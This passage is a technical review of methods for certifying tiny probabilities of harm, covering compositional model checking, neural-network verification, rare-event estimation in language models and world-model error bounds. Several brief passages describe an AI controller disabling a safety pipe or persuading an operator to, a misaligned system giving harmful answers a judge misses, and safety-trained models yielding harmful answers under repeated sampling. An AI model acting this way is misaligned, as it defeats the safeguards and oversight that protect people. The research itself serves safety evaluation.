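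The published version of this rule also lets each component rely on an assumption, and the product can then be too low. Take two copies of the device, each of which gets a warning with probability at least 0.8. Each fails with probability at most 0.02, so the rule gives at most 0.0004 for both failing. But the assumptions allow an adversary to withhold both warnings on the same occasions, which gives the failures a common cause. Both devices then fail with probability 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.002, five times that bound. When neither component needs an assumption, the product of their certificates shows that the rule is sound.

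### How much precision does one join cost?

Kwiatkowska and colleagues tried the method on two protocols, with very different results. In the first, several processes on a network use shared random coins to agree on a value, and an error means they fail to agree within a set number of rounds. Wherever an ordinary model checker could compute the answer, the compositional bound matched it to every printed digit, down to an error probability of 0.000002. That model had 672,000 states, and checking it took 6 seconds in parts, compared with 8 minutes as a whole. On the largest model, which had 2 billion states, the ordinary model checker ran out of memory, while the compositional method gave an error bound of 0.000623 in about 4 minutes.

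The second protocol, Zeroconf, lets a device choose its own network address after sending probes to check that the address is free. An error means choosing an address already in use. The model had only two components, and so only one join.

| Probes sent | True probability of error | Certified by parts | Bound divided by truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 16 |
| 4 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 420 |
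| 6 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 9,600 |
| 8 | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 9,500 |

With four or more probes, the protocol meets a threshold of one in a million, but the compositional proof can't establish this. Going from two probes to six makes the protocol about 800 times safer but hardly changes the bound. Verification by parts also saved only 110 seconds for eight probes, taking 32 seconds compared with 142 for the exact calculation. On a related question, whether the device has an address by a deadline, one setting gave a bound of 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ for a true risk of 2.0 × 10⁻⁸, which is well below the threshold.

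The loss depends on what the assumption leaves out. We can treat the valve and the tank as separate components and use a single promise about the valve in the proof for the tank. All three promises in the next table are true.

| Promise about the valve | Bound on a spill within a day |
|---|---|
| With probability at least 0.976, it never jams all day | 0.024 |
| With probability at least 0.999977, it never jams twice in a row | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ |
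| In every hour, whatever happened before, it jams with probability at most 1/1000 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

The first promise allows a valve that works perfectly on most days and stays jammed all day on the rest, so the proof has to cover that valve, although the real one is nothing like it. The second promise has the same weakness on a smaller scale. The third renews the limit on the adversary every hour, so the small probabilities can still be multiplied together.

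Finding a good assumption is the hard part. Kwiatkowska and colleagues wrote all their assumptions by hand, using what they knew about the protocols. *Compositional Verification of Probabilistic Systems using Learning* (Feng, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2010) generates assumptions automatically with L*, an algorithm that learns finite automata. According to *Assume-Guarantee Abstraction Refinement for Probabilistic Systems* (Komuravelli, Pasareanu and Clarke, 2012), the main challenge is finding small assumptions, and learning methods may never finish. One reason is that the rules may be incomplete, meaning a true property may have no assumption that proves it.

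Komuravelli and colleagues instead let the assumption be a small probabilistic automaton, which can express a promise like the third one in the table. Rules of this kind can be complete because a component can always serve as its own assumption, but using it that way saves the verifier no work.

Mertens and colleagues extend both styles of reasoning to components whose probabilities are uncertain. In one version, the probabilities are formulas in shared unknowns, such as the level of radio interference, and the bound must hold for every permitted value. The same unknown can appear in several components, so engineers can express a common cause. In the other version, each step has its own set of possible distributions, and an imaginary opponent called "nature" picks one each time. The rules remain sound if nature may react to everything that has happened so far and if any mixture of allowed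 distributions is also allowed. They don't carry over directly if nature must make each choice once and keep to it.

### Rooms and doors

Components can also run one after another, like rooms that a robot crosses. *Compositional Probabilistic Model Checking with String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, Eberhart and colleagues, 2023) describes such systems with string diagrams, in which each box is a Markov decision process and each wire joins an exit of one box to an entrance of another. Its algorithm computes expected rewards by going through every fixed way of choosing actions inside each box, which is infeasible for large boxes.

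The best choice inside a room depends on what lies behind its doors. One way of crossing a room may reach its two doors with probabilities 0.2 and 0.4, and another with 0.3 and 0.1. If harm lies behind one of the doors, a verifier needs the worst choice, which also depends on what lies behind them. Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs*, bound the whole set of best trade-offs between exit probabilities for each room, using an upper and a lower approximation. They then replace the room with a tiny model that has only its entrances and exits.

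If the robot can only move forwards, errors add up from room to room. For two rooms in a row, the total error is at most the second room's error, plus the first room's error times its number of exits, plus any error the verifier adds by approximating the result again. A thousand rooms with one exit each, all known to within 10⁻⁴, could have a total error of 0.1. For a threshold of one in a million, each room's error would have to be around 10⁻⁹, the same limit as for each of the thousand components at the start.

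Loops can magnify errors much more. In one example, a room leads to the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009 and sends the robot back to try again with probability 0.99. The chance of eventually reaching the goal is then between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so the loop has turned an error of 0.008 into one of 0.8. The upper figure is still nine times the lower one, however, so a verifier that tracks ratios would cope better with tiny probabilities, provided it also has a very precise figure for the chance of going round again. Changing that chance from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the result.

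The method handled a one-way grid of 250 by 250 rooms with 660 million states in 141 seconds. The grid contained only 14 kinds of room, with about 149,000 states between them, and the tool analysed each kind once. The final error was 3 × 10⁻²⁴, presumably because a robot has almost no chance of getting through 499 rooms with holes in the floor. When dice games replaced the rooms, the error with the same settings was 7 × 10⁻⁴, which is 700 times the running threshold. With a coarser setting the error was 1, which is uninformative for a probability.

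The method performed poorly when doors were two-way. On a grid with 850,000 states, it ran out of time after 15 minutes, while the ordinary method finished in 19 seconds. Rooms with more than three exits were especially difficult because every exit adds a dimension to the trade-offs, so the verifier had to handle at the doors the dimensions it had avoided inside the rooms. A later paper on string diagrams, *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025), concerns events that happen with probability 1, so it doesn't help with small probabilities.

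### Reusing a certificate after a change

Neural certificates can cover one stage of a task at a time. Žikelić and colleagues did this in 2023 for a robot that moves through nine rooms, with a separate neural policy and certificate for each step from one room to the next. *VeRecycle* (Lutz, Spaan and Lukina, 2025) uses the same rooms as a benchmark. Each policy starts close to the centre of one room and ends close to the centre of another. Its certificate holds from every point in the starting area, whatever happened earlier, so the success probabilities multiply along the route.

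VeRecycle updates the failure bound when part of the building changes, for example because someone has spilled water in one room. Certifying a policy and its certificate again from scratch took 919 seconds on average. Lutz and colleagues instead treat any entry into the changed region as harmful. If the certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least m everywhere in the changed region, the robot enters that region with probability at most 1/m. The new bound on failure is therefore the larger of the old bound and 1/m. They proved that the same certificate can't support a tighter bound without knowing more about the change, since the region might trap the robot forever.

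In the example, water in a neighbouring room lowers the guaranteed probability that one step succeeds from 0.88 to 0.70. Calculating this took about a thousand times less computation than certifying again. Over the whole route, the guaranteed probability of success averaged 0.38 with reused certificates, 0.20 with new certificates trained from scratch, and 0.42 with old certificates that the learner refined.

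These figures are very far from a threshold of one in a million, and reusing a certificate at that level would be hard. Under the formula, V must be at least a million throughout the changed region to keep a bound of 10⁻⁶, so the old proof must already have shown that the system almost never goes there. If V drops to 20,000 at even one point of the region, the bound rises to 5 × 10⁻⁵. A change in a place the system visits every day always requires a new proof.

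### A simple safeguard around an untrusted controller

Combining the bounds for individual components keeps the bound for the whole system tiny when the components affect each other only through a few simple signals and each component's guarantee holds whatever happened before. A large neural network that reads every sensor and controls every actuator is the opposite case, because a single flaw in it can make everything fail together. A designer can still put a small, well-understood component between the network and the harm it could cause.

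Suppose an AI of unknown quality controls the tank's valve, and a relief pipe opens whenever the tank is about to overflow. The pipe fails with probability 1/1000 each time, whatever happened before. If we assume nothing about the AI, it might never open the valve. The pipe would then have to open every three hours, or eight times a day, and the daily probability of a spill could reach 0.008. With the original controller, which orders the valve open every hour, the same pipe brings that probability down to 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹.

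A fairly weak guarantee about the AI is enough to meet the threshold. If the tank needs the relief pipe on at most one day in 8,000, the probability of a spill is at most 0.008/8,000, or one in a million. About 24,000 simulated days without any use of the pipe would support that guarantee at 95 percent confidence, whereas testing the threshold directly would take 3 million days. The resulting bound on spills is then also statistical, and it holds only if the AI cannot affect the pipe. An AI that could disable the pipe, or persuade an operator to disable it, could cause both failures.

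## Can bounds be certified for large neural networks?

When no simple part like the relief pipe can block the harm a neural network could cause, the bound must cover the behaviour of the network itself. The network may be the policy or a learned part of the world model that predicts how the surroundings respond. In both cases the inputs have a known probability distribution, and the task is to find an upper bound on the probability of a forbidden output. Badings and colleagues' neural certificates reached bounds of one in a million for controllers with two or three state variables, but a language model takes thousands of words as input at once.

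### Branch and bound

The standard sound method divides the inputs into boxes, as GuBPI does for programs, but uses a better way to bound a network's outputs within each box.

A typical artificial neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. This rule is called ReLU. Consider a network with two independent random inputs, x and y, each equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. One neuron computes ReLU(x − y), another computes ReLU(y − x), and the network outputs their sum. If an output above 0.9 counts as harm, the true probability of harm is 0.01.

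Interval arithmetic puts each neuron between 0 and 1, so it can only show that the output is at most 2. A *linear relaxation* does better. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the straight line (z + 1)/2. With z = x − y, the output is therefore at most

(z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1,

because the two z terms cancel. CROWN, a widely used algorithm, carries such linear upper and lower limits through every layer of a network.

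The limit of 1 is still above 0.9, so the verifier has to split the box:

1. Cutting both inputs in half gives four boxes. In the two where x and y lie in the same half, the relaxation shows that the output is at most 0.5. The other two boxes are undecided, so the probability of harm is at most 1/2.
2. Cutting the undecided boxes into quarters leaves one undecided piece in each, and the bound falls to 1/8.
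3. Another round lowers it to 1/32, or about 0.03.

This method is called *branch and bound*. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) always split the undecided boxes with the highest probability next. They proved that the bounds are sound at every moment, so a user can stop whenever they are tight enough. Under mild conditions, the lower and upper bounds also converge to the true probability.

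### How tight are the results?

The usual benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that together steer crewless aircraft away from collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. Boetius and colleagues bounded how often three of these networks break one of their safety rules when all inputs are equally likely. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the same rule with bell-curve inputs, as well as a controller for landing a rocket. Its method samples the network to estimate where safe inputs give way to unsafe ones, then divides the input space into boxes along that boundary. CROWN checks each box, so the sampling affects the speed and tightness of the result but not its soundness.

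| Network | Source | Inputs | Hidden neurons | Width of the certified range | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu 4,9 | Boetius and colleagues | 5 | 300 | 0.0021 | 1 hour |
| ACAS Xu 4,3 | Boetius and colleagues | 5 | 300 | 0.0063 | 1 hour |
| ACAS Xu 1-6 | Li and colleagues | 5 | 300 | 0.015 | 47 seconds |
| ACAS Xu 3-7 | Li and colleagues | 5 | 300 | 0.076 | 6 minutes |
| Rocket lander, best case | Li and colleagues | 9 | 100 | 0.079 | 13 seconds |
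| Rocket lander, worst case | Li and colleagues | 9 | 100 | 0.65 | 34 seconds |

None of these results comes near the threshold of one in a million. The lowest upper bound on harm is 0.0029, for ACAS Xu 4,9. No sound method could prove a much lower bound for that network, because its true rate of violations is about 0.0015. For network 1-6, Li and colleagues found no unsafe boxes, so its true risk may be zero, but the undecided boxes leave an upper bound of 0.015, 15,000 times the threshold. Their program stops when no undecided box has a probability above 10⁻⁵, so at least 1,500 undecided boxes must have remained.

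More computing time would tighten the bounds for networks with five inputs. An older tool, ProVe_SLR, took between 4.5 and 12.5 hours to compute the exact violation rates of three ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs. The rocket lander network has much looser bounds even though it has only a third as many neurons as an ACAS Xu network, probably because it has nine inputs.

Boetius and colleagues saw the same pattern in networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With a single layer of ten neurons, their tool handled up to seven inputs in less than 30 minutes but did not finish within an hour with eight. When they kept four inputs and enlarged the network to up to 10,000 neurons, the running time hardly changed. They caution that the larger networks were no better at the task, so they may not have learned anything more complicated.

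In theory, the problem is as hard as the counting problems discussed earlier. Marzari and colleagues proved in 2023 that counting a network's unsafe inputs is #P-complete.

### Splitting neurons instead of inputs

An image has hundreds or thousands of inputs, too many to cut each one even once. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead. One branch covers the inputs for which a chosen neuron's total is negative, and the other covers the rest. Within each branch, that neuron's output is a single linear function of its total, so it no longer needs a relaxation.

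This made it possible to verify networks with up to 3,072 inputs, but for a much easier question. Wang and Tsiotras added a little random noise to an image and asked whether the network still classified it correctly with probability at least 0.95. That allows a failure rate 50,000 times the running threshold. They estimated the probability of each branch by sampling because exact calculation was too slow, so their final answers are statistical, with confidence mostly above 99.99 percent.

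The next table shows how depth affects the share of problems solved within two minutes for networks that recognise handwritten digits, with 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer. PROVEN, an earlier method, relaxes the whole network once and never splits.

| Hidden layers | PROVEN | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 100% |
| 6 | 20% | 93% |
| 10 | 7% | 57% |

### Why depth makes bounds looser

Interval arithmetic gives the simplest example of the problem. Suppose a layer replaces two numbers, a and b, with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A second identical layer restores the original numbers, so if both start between −1 and 1, they are back in that range after ten layers. But interval arithmetic does not track how the two numbers are related, so its ranges widen by a factor of √2 at each layer. After ten layers, its bounds for each number are −32 and 32.

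Linear relaxation avoids this loss when every neuron is known to be on or off, because it can then keep exact linear formulas whose shared terms cancel. If a neuron could be either, the method has to enclose its output between two lines. The gap between the lines makes the range passed to the next layer too wide, so more neurons there become undecided and their lines are further apart. Splitting an undecided neuron into an on case and an off case removes its gap, but a network with 10,000 undecided neurons has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ combinations of cases.

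Bounds are even harder to certify for a learned world model. If a network predicts the next state from the current one, running it for 1,000 steps amounts to running a network 1,000 times as deep.

The size of the threshold may be a smaller obstacle. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026), a paper on testing statistical risk models, certifies a network with 3,200 units without sampling. The inputs have bell-curve noise, so every linear bound also has a bell-curve distribution. The basic version of the method gives each unit a safety margin of 4.47 standard deviations, which keeps the chance that any margin fails to at most 0.025. Another 0.025 is allowed for the final output, so the total chance of failure is at most 0.05.

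For a total of one in a million, the same addition rule would require margins of about 6.4 standard deviations, only 43 percent wider. The final output would have to clear its limit by 4.9 standard deviations instead of 2. So a network with a very large margin of safety might be certifiable at a tiny threshold if the relaxation is fairly tight. But wider margins leave more neurons undecided, which could easily make the bound useless in a deep network.

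### Shorter proofs through understanding

Knowing how a network works might let a verifier check fewer cases. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network by finding the algorithm it has learned. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned such explanations into proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers, each from a list of 64, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs. One way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on all of them. A threshold of one in a million would allow at most 16 wrong answers.

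The shorter proofs instead rely on an explanation of how the network works. Roughly, it attends most to the largest number and copies that number to the output. A proof can check separately how strongly the network's attention favors larger numbers and how reliably the network copies them, without trying every combination. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the network and generally proved lower accuracies, but more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

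"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" identifies the main obstacle as "compounding structureless errors". An explanation replaces each part of the network with a simple pattern plus a small remainder with no apparent structure. A proof must allow for all the remainders pushing the answer in the same harmful direction. If there are 10,000 remainders of equal size with random signs, their sum is typically about 100 times the size of one remainder, but in the worst case it is 10,000 times. The proof has to assume the worst case unless it examines the remainders in detail, which makes it long again.

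A follow-up by Yip, Agrawal, Chan and Gross studied the layer of ReLU neurons in a network that does modular addition, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. They found that each neuron computes the area of one rectangle under a curve, so the layer approximates an integral. This let them aim for a useful bound that could be computed in time proportional to the number of parameters. Finding this explanation took expert work, even though the network had only one layer and its task was chosen for its mathematical structure.

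### Giving up soundness

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, says it is trying to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its researchers accept estimates in place of proofs. If the remainders in a network look unrelated, an estimate may treat them as independent and let them cancel, until someone finds a reason not to. Christiano, Neyman and Xu called this the "presumption of independence" in 2022.

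Wu and Hilton tested the idea on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each network random text from eight sources, such as computer code or English words, and asked how often it would predict a particular next token (a word or part of a word). They ran each model 4.3 billion times per source and chose tokens whose measured probabilities were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, in which most of these tokens would never appear.

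Two of the methods are forms of importance sampling. The simpler one samples input tokens more often if they raise the target token's score on average. The other changes the input one token at a time in a random walk that favours high scores, so it can also find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together.

The other approach, *activation extrapolation*, does not look for inputs that produce the target. Its main version works like this:

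1. Run the network on ordinary inputs and record the activations, the numbers inside the network, just before the final step.
2. Split each record into a part along one direction, chosen because it leads to the target token, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with it.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, as if they were independent. The 65,536 records yield 4.3 billion artificial ones.
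4. Count how many of the artificial records produce the target token.

Both approaches beat plain sampling, and importance sampling was usually more accurate. Wu and Hilton still see more promise in activation extrapolation, because importance sampling has to find actual inputs that cause the behaviour. In the earlier example of a floodgate that opens on one 40-bit message, finding the message may be hopeless. Studying the controller's internal activations might still reveal that something could open the gate.

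However, the assumption of independence can fail badly. Suppose the first part is large on one input in 1,000, and the remainder is large on exactly the same inputs, positive on half of them and negative on the other half. The two are then uncorrelated. If harm requires both to be large and positive, its true probability is 1/2000. The estimate from the artificial records is 1/1000 × 1/2000, or 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would fall below a threshold of one in a million although the true risk is 500 times that threshold.

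### Errors in either direction

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same range of probabilities, from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. They found that importance sampling often returns zero for the rarest tokens because it never finds an input that produces them. Wu and Hilton had corrected for zeros with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. In these tests, activation extrapolation tended instead to overestimate the probability of rare events.

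Parulekar and Liu's own method applies multilevel splitting to the activations. It first fits a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve's to the recorded activations. Each stage of splitting then brings the activations closer to producing the target. The procedure has no systematic error for the *fitted* distribution, but the real activations may be distributed differently, and the difference is likely to matter most in the tail.

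Which method came out ahead depended on how the comparison scored mistakes. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat the strongest earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer networks and nearly tied on the two-layer network. Wu and Hilton's main score penalises underestimates more heavily. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

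which is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 for one ten times too high. Under scores like this, activation extrapolation could win because it erred on the high side. Parulekar and Liu suggest that audits of catastrophic risk may prefer such a method. That is sensible, but a tendency to overestimate in past tests is not an upper bound for the next network.

### Competing with random sampling

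The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since turned to simpler networks and a more precise goal. In 2025, its *Competing with sampling* set out an agenda of predicting neural network outputs better than random sampling does. The agenda depends on a conjecture called the *matching sampling principle*. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the principle is that for any quantity random sampling can estimate, there should be a "mechanistic" algorithm that does at least as well by using the network's structure.

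The first results concern networks with random weights. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a way to estimate such a network's average output over bell-curve inputs without running the network. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a plain network of stacked layers.) For a single neuron whose input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) can be calculated directly as 1/√(2π), or about 0.4. In a wide layer with random weights, each neuron adds up many small contributions, so its total roughly follows a bell curve. The algorithm can therefore pass a description of the distribution from layer to layer. For wide networks, it was more accurate than sampling both in theory and in practice.

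The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also extended mechanistic estimation to averages of random products and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* credits the principle with generating many concrete technical problems, which is a good sign for a research programme.

This is still far from a bound on catastrophe risk. Training gives a network structure that random weights lack, and harmful behaviour would be part of that structure. An average is also much easier to estimate than the probability of a rare event. An error of one part in a thousand is excellent for an average output but far too large for estimating a probability of 10⁻⁶. Matching a million random runs would not be enough to estimate a probability of 10⁻¹², so an algorithm would have to do far better than sampling to help with events this rare.

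### Tail risks in language models

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer many times and then a harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five models, with 1 billion to 14 billion parameters, that developers had trained to refuse such requests. They compared each model's most predictable answer with 10,000 randomly sampled ones.

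| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | Requests with at least one in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate the probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model. They shifted its activations along a direction that separates harmful from harmless answers, and mixed in the original model to keep the behaviour close to the original's. In some versions, the unsafe model generated only the first few words and the original finished the answer. They then used importance sampling to correct for the change. The estimates matched those from plain sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴.

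The comparison can't confirm much smaller estimates. Even a request that produced ten harmful answers in 10,000 tries has a 95 percent confidence interval from 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.8 × 10⁻³. For one request to Phi-4, the method estimated a probability of 5.0 × 10⁻¹², which is too small to check with any practical amount of plain sampling. The method can also miss harmful answers that the unsafe version rarely gives, just as the importance sampler for the tank missed the clogs.

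Rewording a request could greatly change the estimated probability. Another AI model wrote 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, without trying to defeat the safety training. One paraphrase of the request with the estimate of 5.0 × 10⁻¹² had an estimated probability of 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. A bound for one wording is therefore almost useless for another.

Angell and colleagues used how risk varied across requests to predict the highest risk among new ones. For example, if one request in 1,000 has a risk above some level, 3,000 random requests have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. The predictions were accurate for test requests chosen at random from the same set of paraphrases, but an attacker would deliberately look for unusual ones.

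### How high are the statistical bounds?

Plain sampling gives the same statistical bound for a language model as for the tank. If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers to a request, the probability of a harmful one is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95 percent confidence. This bound applies to the 82 percent of requests for which Olmo-3-7B never gave a harmful answer. If the bound has to hold for all 313 requests at once, it rises to about 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, nearly 900 times the running threshold of one in a million. Lowering each request's bound to that threshold, without adjusting for the number of requests, would take 3 million answers per request, or about 940 million in total.

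Those bounds also cover only the requests on the list. Wang and colleagues, whose version of splitting learns its own measure of progress, address the more useful question of how likely a violation is in any one turn of a conversation if a certain fraction of users are attackers. If one turn in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 1 percent of attacks succeed, attacks alone contribute a one-in-a-million chance of a violation per turn. A certificate for this probability would depend on assumptions about who the users are and which attacks they know. Even under those assumptions, Wang and colleagues' method gives no upper bound on the risk.

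All these figures depend on a judge, usually another AI model, to decide which answers are harmful. Angell and colleagues warn that judges make mistakes and that a sufficiently capable misaligned system could produce harmful answers that go undetected. Sampling millions more answers would not correct these errors.

### Can an estimate support a safety claim?

The main objection to ARC's approach is that an estimate guarantees nothing when its assumptions fail. If a method estimates the risk at 10⁻⁹, 1,000 times below the threshold, that margin is reassuring only if the estimate can't be off by more than a factor of 1,000. Nobody has proved any such limit on the error for trained networks.

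Training makes the problem worse. Wu and Hilton hope that developers will eventually train networks to lower the estimated probability of bad behaviour. This is harmless with a certified bound, because any network with a low bound has a low risk in the model. But if developers train on an estimate, training may reduce the risk, or it may find networks for which the estimate is too low. In the example of the two dependent parts, training could cut the estimated risk by a factor of 1,000 just by making the network's harmful signals occur together.

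ARC replies that expecting a proof for a large network is unrealistic, because the proof would have to rule out every unlucky coincidence among billions of parameters, even those nobody has reason to expect. The evidence so far supports this. Sound methods are already hard to apply to networks with nine inputs, and the compact proofs are for networks that pick the largest of a few numbers. A regulator who required a certified bound for the whole network would currently have to reject every large language model.

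But the difficulty of proof doesn't make an estimate more reliable. That difficulty may mean developers should not use such a network where a catastrophe is possible, unless something simpler limits the damage. Where plain sampling can give a statistical bound as low as the threshold, that bound is also better than an estimate.

Estimates would be most valuable for risks that sampling can't detect, such as a hidden trigger or a probability of 10⁻¹², but nobody can check the estimates in those cases. Wu and Hilton needed 4.3 billion runs to measure their true probabilities, and even then a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ would appear only about four times. An estimate can still show that a system is dangerous, particularly if the method also finds an input that causes the harm, because anyone can then confirm the harm by running the network on that input.

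## How accurate must the world model be?

To draw a conclusion about the world from a certified bound, we also need a limit on the world model's error. The required accuracy depends greatly on how we measure that error.

### Errors that add

Write Q for probabilities in the model and P for probabilities in the world. The *total variation distance* between them is the largest difference between P(A) and Q(A) for any event A. If this distance is ε, then

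P(A) ≤ Q(A) + ε,

so the true risk can exceed the certified one by ε. As with any additive error, a safer design hardly helps. Certifying a threshold of one in a million takes a model accurate to better than one in a million over the whole horizon, even if harm is impossible in the model.

Leaving out a single hazard can use up that allowance. Suppose frost blocks the tank's valve for six hours on one day per century, causing a spill each time, and the world model omits frost but is otherwise perfect. The distance is then about 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ per day, and the true risk is 27 times the threshold.

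Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for how model errors build up over time. If a proof shows that a policy is safe for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, then the policy should be safe in the world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If the world model has a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, the chance that it completes a million steps without an error is 37 percent. Keeping the chance of any error over those million steps below one in a million would require a per-step error chance of 10⁻¹².

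The 37 percent is a guaranteed minimum, and the true figure may be much higher, because the formula treats every error in the model as if it led to harm. Suppose the tank's valve jams with probability 0.002 per hour, while the model uses 0.001. Over a day, the total variation distance is 0.023, so the additive bound on the probability of a spill is also about 0.023. The true probability is only 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, well below the threshold.

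### Errors that multiply

We can get a more useful bound from ratios. For each possible run of the system, the likelihood ratio dP/dQ is how many times likelier the run is in the world than in the model. The true risk P(A) is the average of this ratio in the model, counting only the runs that end in harm. For any α above 1, Hölder's inequality splits that average into two factors:

P(A) ≤ (E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α])^(1/α) × Q(A)^((α−1)/α).

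The first factor depends only on how much the world and the model differ. It is usual to express it through the *Rényi divergence* of order α,

D = ln E_Q[(dP/dQ)^α] / (α − 1),

which is zero when the two agree. Substituting gives

P(A) ≤ exp((α−1)D/α) × Q(A)^((α−1)/α).

*Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Renyi divergence* (2013) develops bounds based on this divergence for rare events, where errors in the model matter most. As α grows, the inequality approaches P(A) ≤ M × Q(A), which holds if no run is more than M times as likely in the world as in the model. The next table shows what each order implies for a divergence of 1.

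| Order α | A certified 10⁻⁶ becomes | Certified bound needed for a true 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 × 10⁻³ | 4 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 10 | 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Infinite (ratio capped at 2.7) | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A safer design does help, since the right-hand side shrinks with Q(A). Engineers have reason to want certified bounds far below the threshold, such as those that exponential certificates produce for short programs, because the extra margin leaves room for errors in the model.

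With a cap, the bound is only a constant factor above the model's probability, but a cap is a strong assumption, and over long runs the factor can be enormous. If the true jam probability is 0.002, a jam is at most twice as likely in the world as in the model. A day on which the valve jams every hour is 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times as likely, so the cap gives no useful bound on a spill. The order-2 bound is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is also too high. At order 8 the bound is 3.9 × 10⁻⁷, about twice the true probability and low enough to pass. *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) therefore searches for the best order and describes the infinite-order bound as much cruder.

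No such method works for a model that leaves out frost. The model gives a particular run of six jams a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, but its real probability is at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. The ratio is so large that the order-2 bound on a spill exceeds 1. If something impossible in the model can happen in the world, the divergence is infinite.

### What could show that a model is close enough?

Both distances involve the true distribution P, which nobody can write down. Data can still help a great deal if the model has the right form and only a few parameters are unknown.

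If the engineers' log shows ten jams in 10,000 hours, about 14 months, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the jam probability is at most 0.0017. If jams are also independent, a spill has probability at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per day. Fourteen months of records then replace the 3 million spill-free days of a direct test. The tank would meet the threshold with any jam probability up to 0.0036, so the model's jam probability can be too low by a factor of 3.6, the cube root of the slack of 45. Mallik and Žikelić automate this kind of calculation for some continuous systems. They divide the possible values of the unknown quantities into a region where the specification provably holds and one where it provably fails, leaving only a small part undecided. Engineers then only need enough data to show that the true values lie in the first region.

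The independence of the jams is much harder to check. If the chance of a third jam after two in a row were 1/10, the risk of a spill would be 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ per day, over twice the threshold. But two jams in a row happen about once in 114 years, so the 14-month log would almost certainly look the same whether or not the jams were independent. The engineers may have good reasons to believe they are. For example, they may know that each jam comes from a separate piece of debris that they always clear within the hour. But this belief would rest on their knowledge of the valves, with very little support from the log.

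This problem is general. *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) considers certificates that a system will eventually reach a target with probability 1. It proves that for an unknown finite model, samples alone cannot support any probabilistic guarantee that a certificate is correct, because a transition too rare to appear in the samples may invalidate it. This obstacle disappears if we know a minimum probability, p_min, for every possible transition. With a p_min of one in a million, a transition that hasn't occurred in 3 million visits to a state is probably impossible. But this assumes that no transition has a probability between zero and p_min, and a transition to catastrophe might well have such a probability.

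Ratios have the same problem. *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* (2019) recommends Rényi divergences for describing uncertainty about the tail of a distribution. The divergence D depends on how often the likelihood ratio is very large, and nearly all of it can come from a handful of runs that no data set contains. A limit on D therefore has to come from physics, the system's design, or an assumption.

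### Sets of models

Engineers who don't know a probability can put a range in the model instead. An interval Markov decision process has a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability, and the verifier uses the worst values within those limits. A *credal set* is more general and can be any convex set of probability distributions. An upper bound on risk for the whole set must be at least as high as the risk under its worst distribution.

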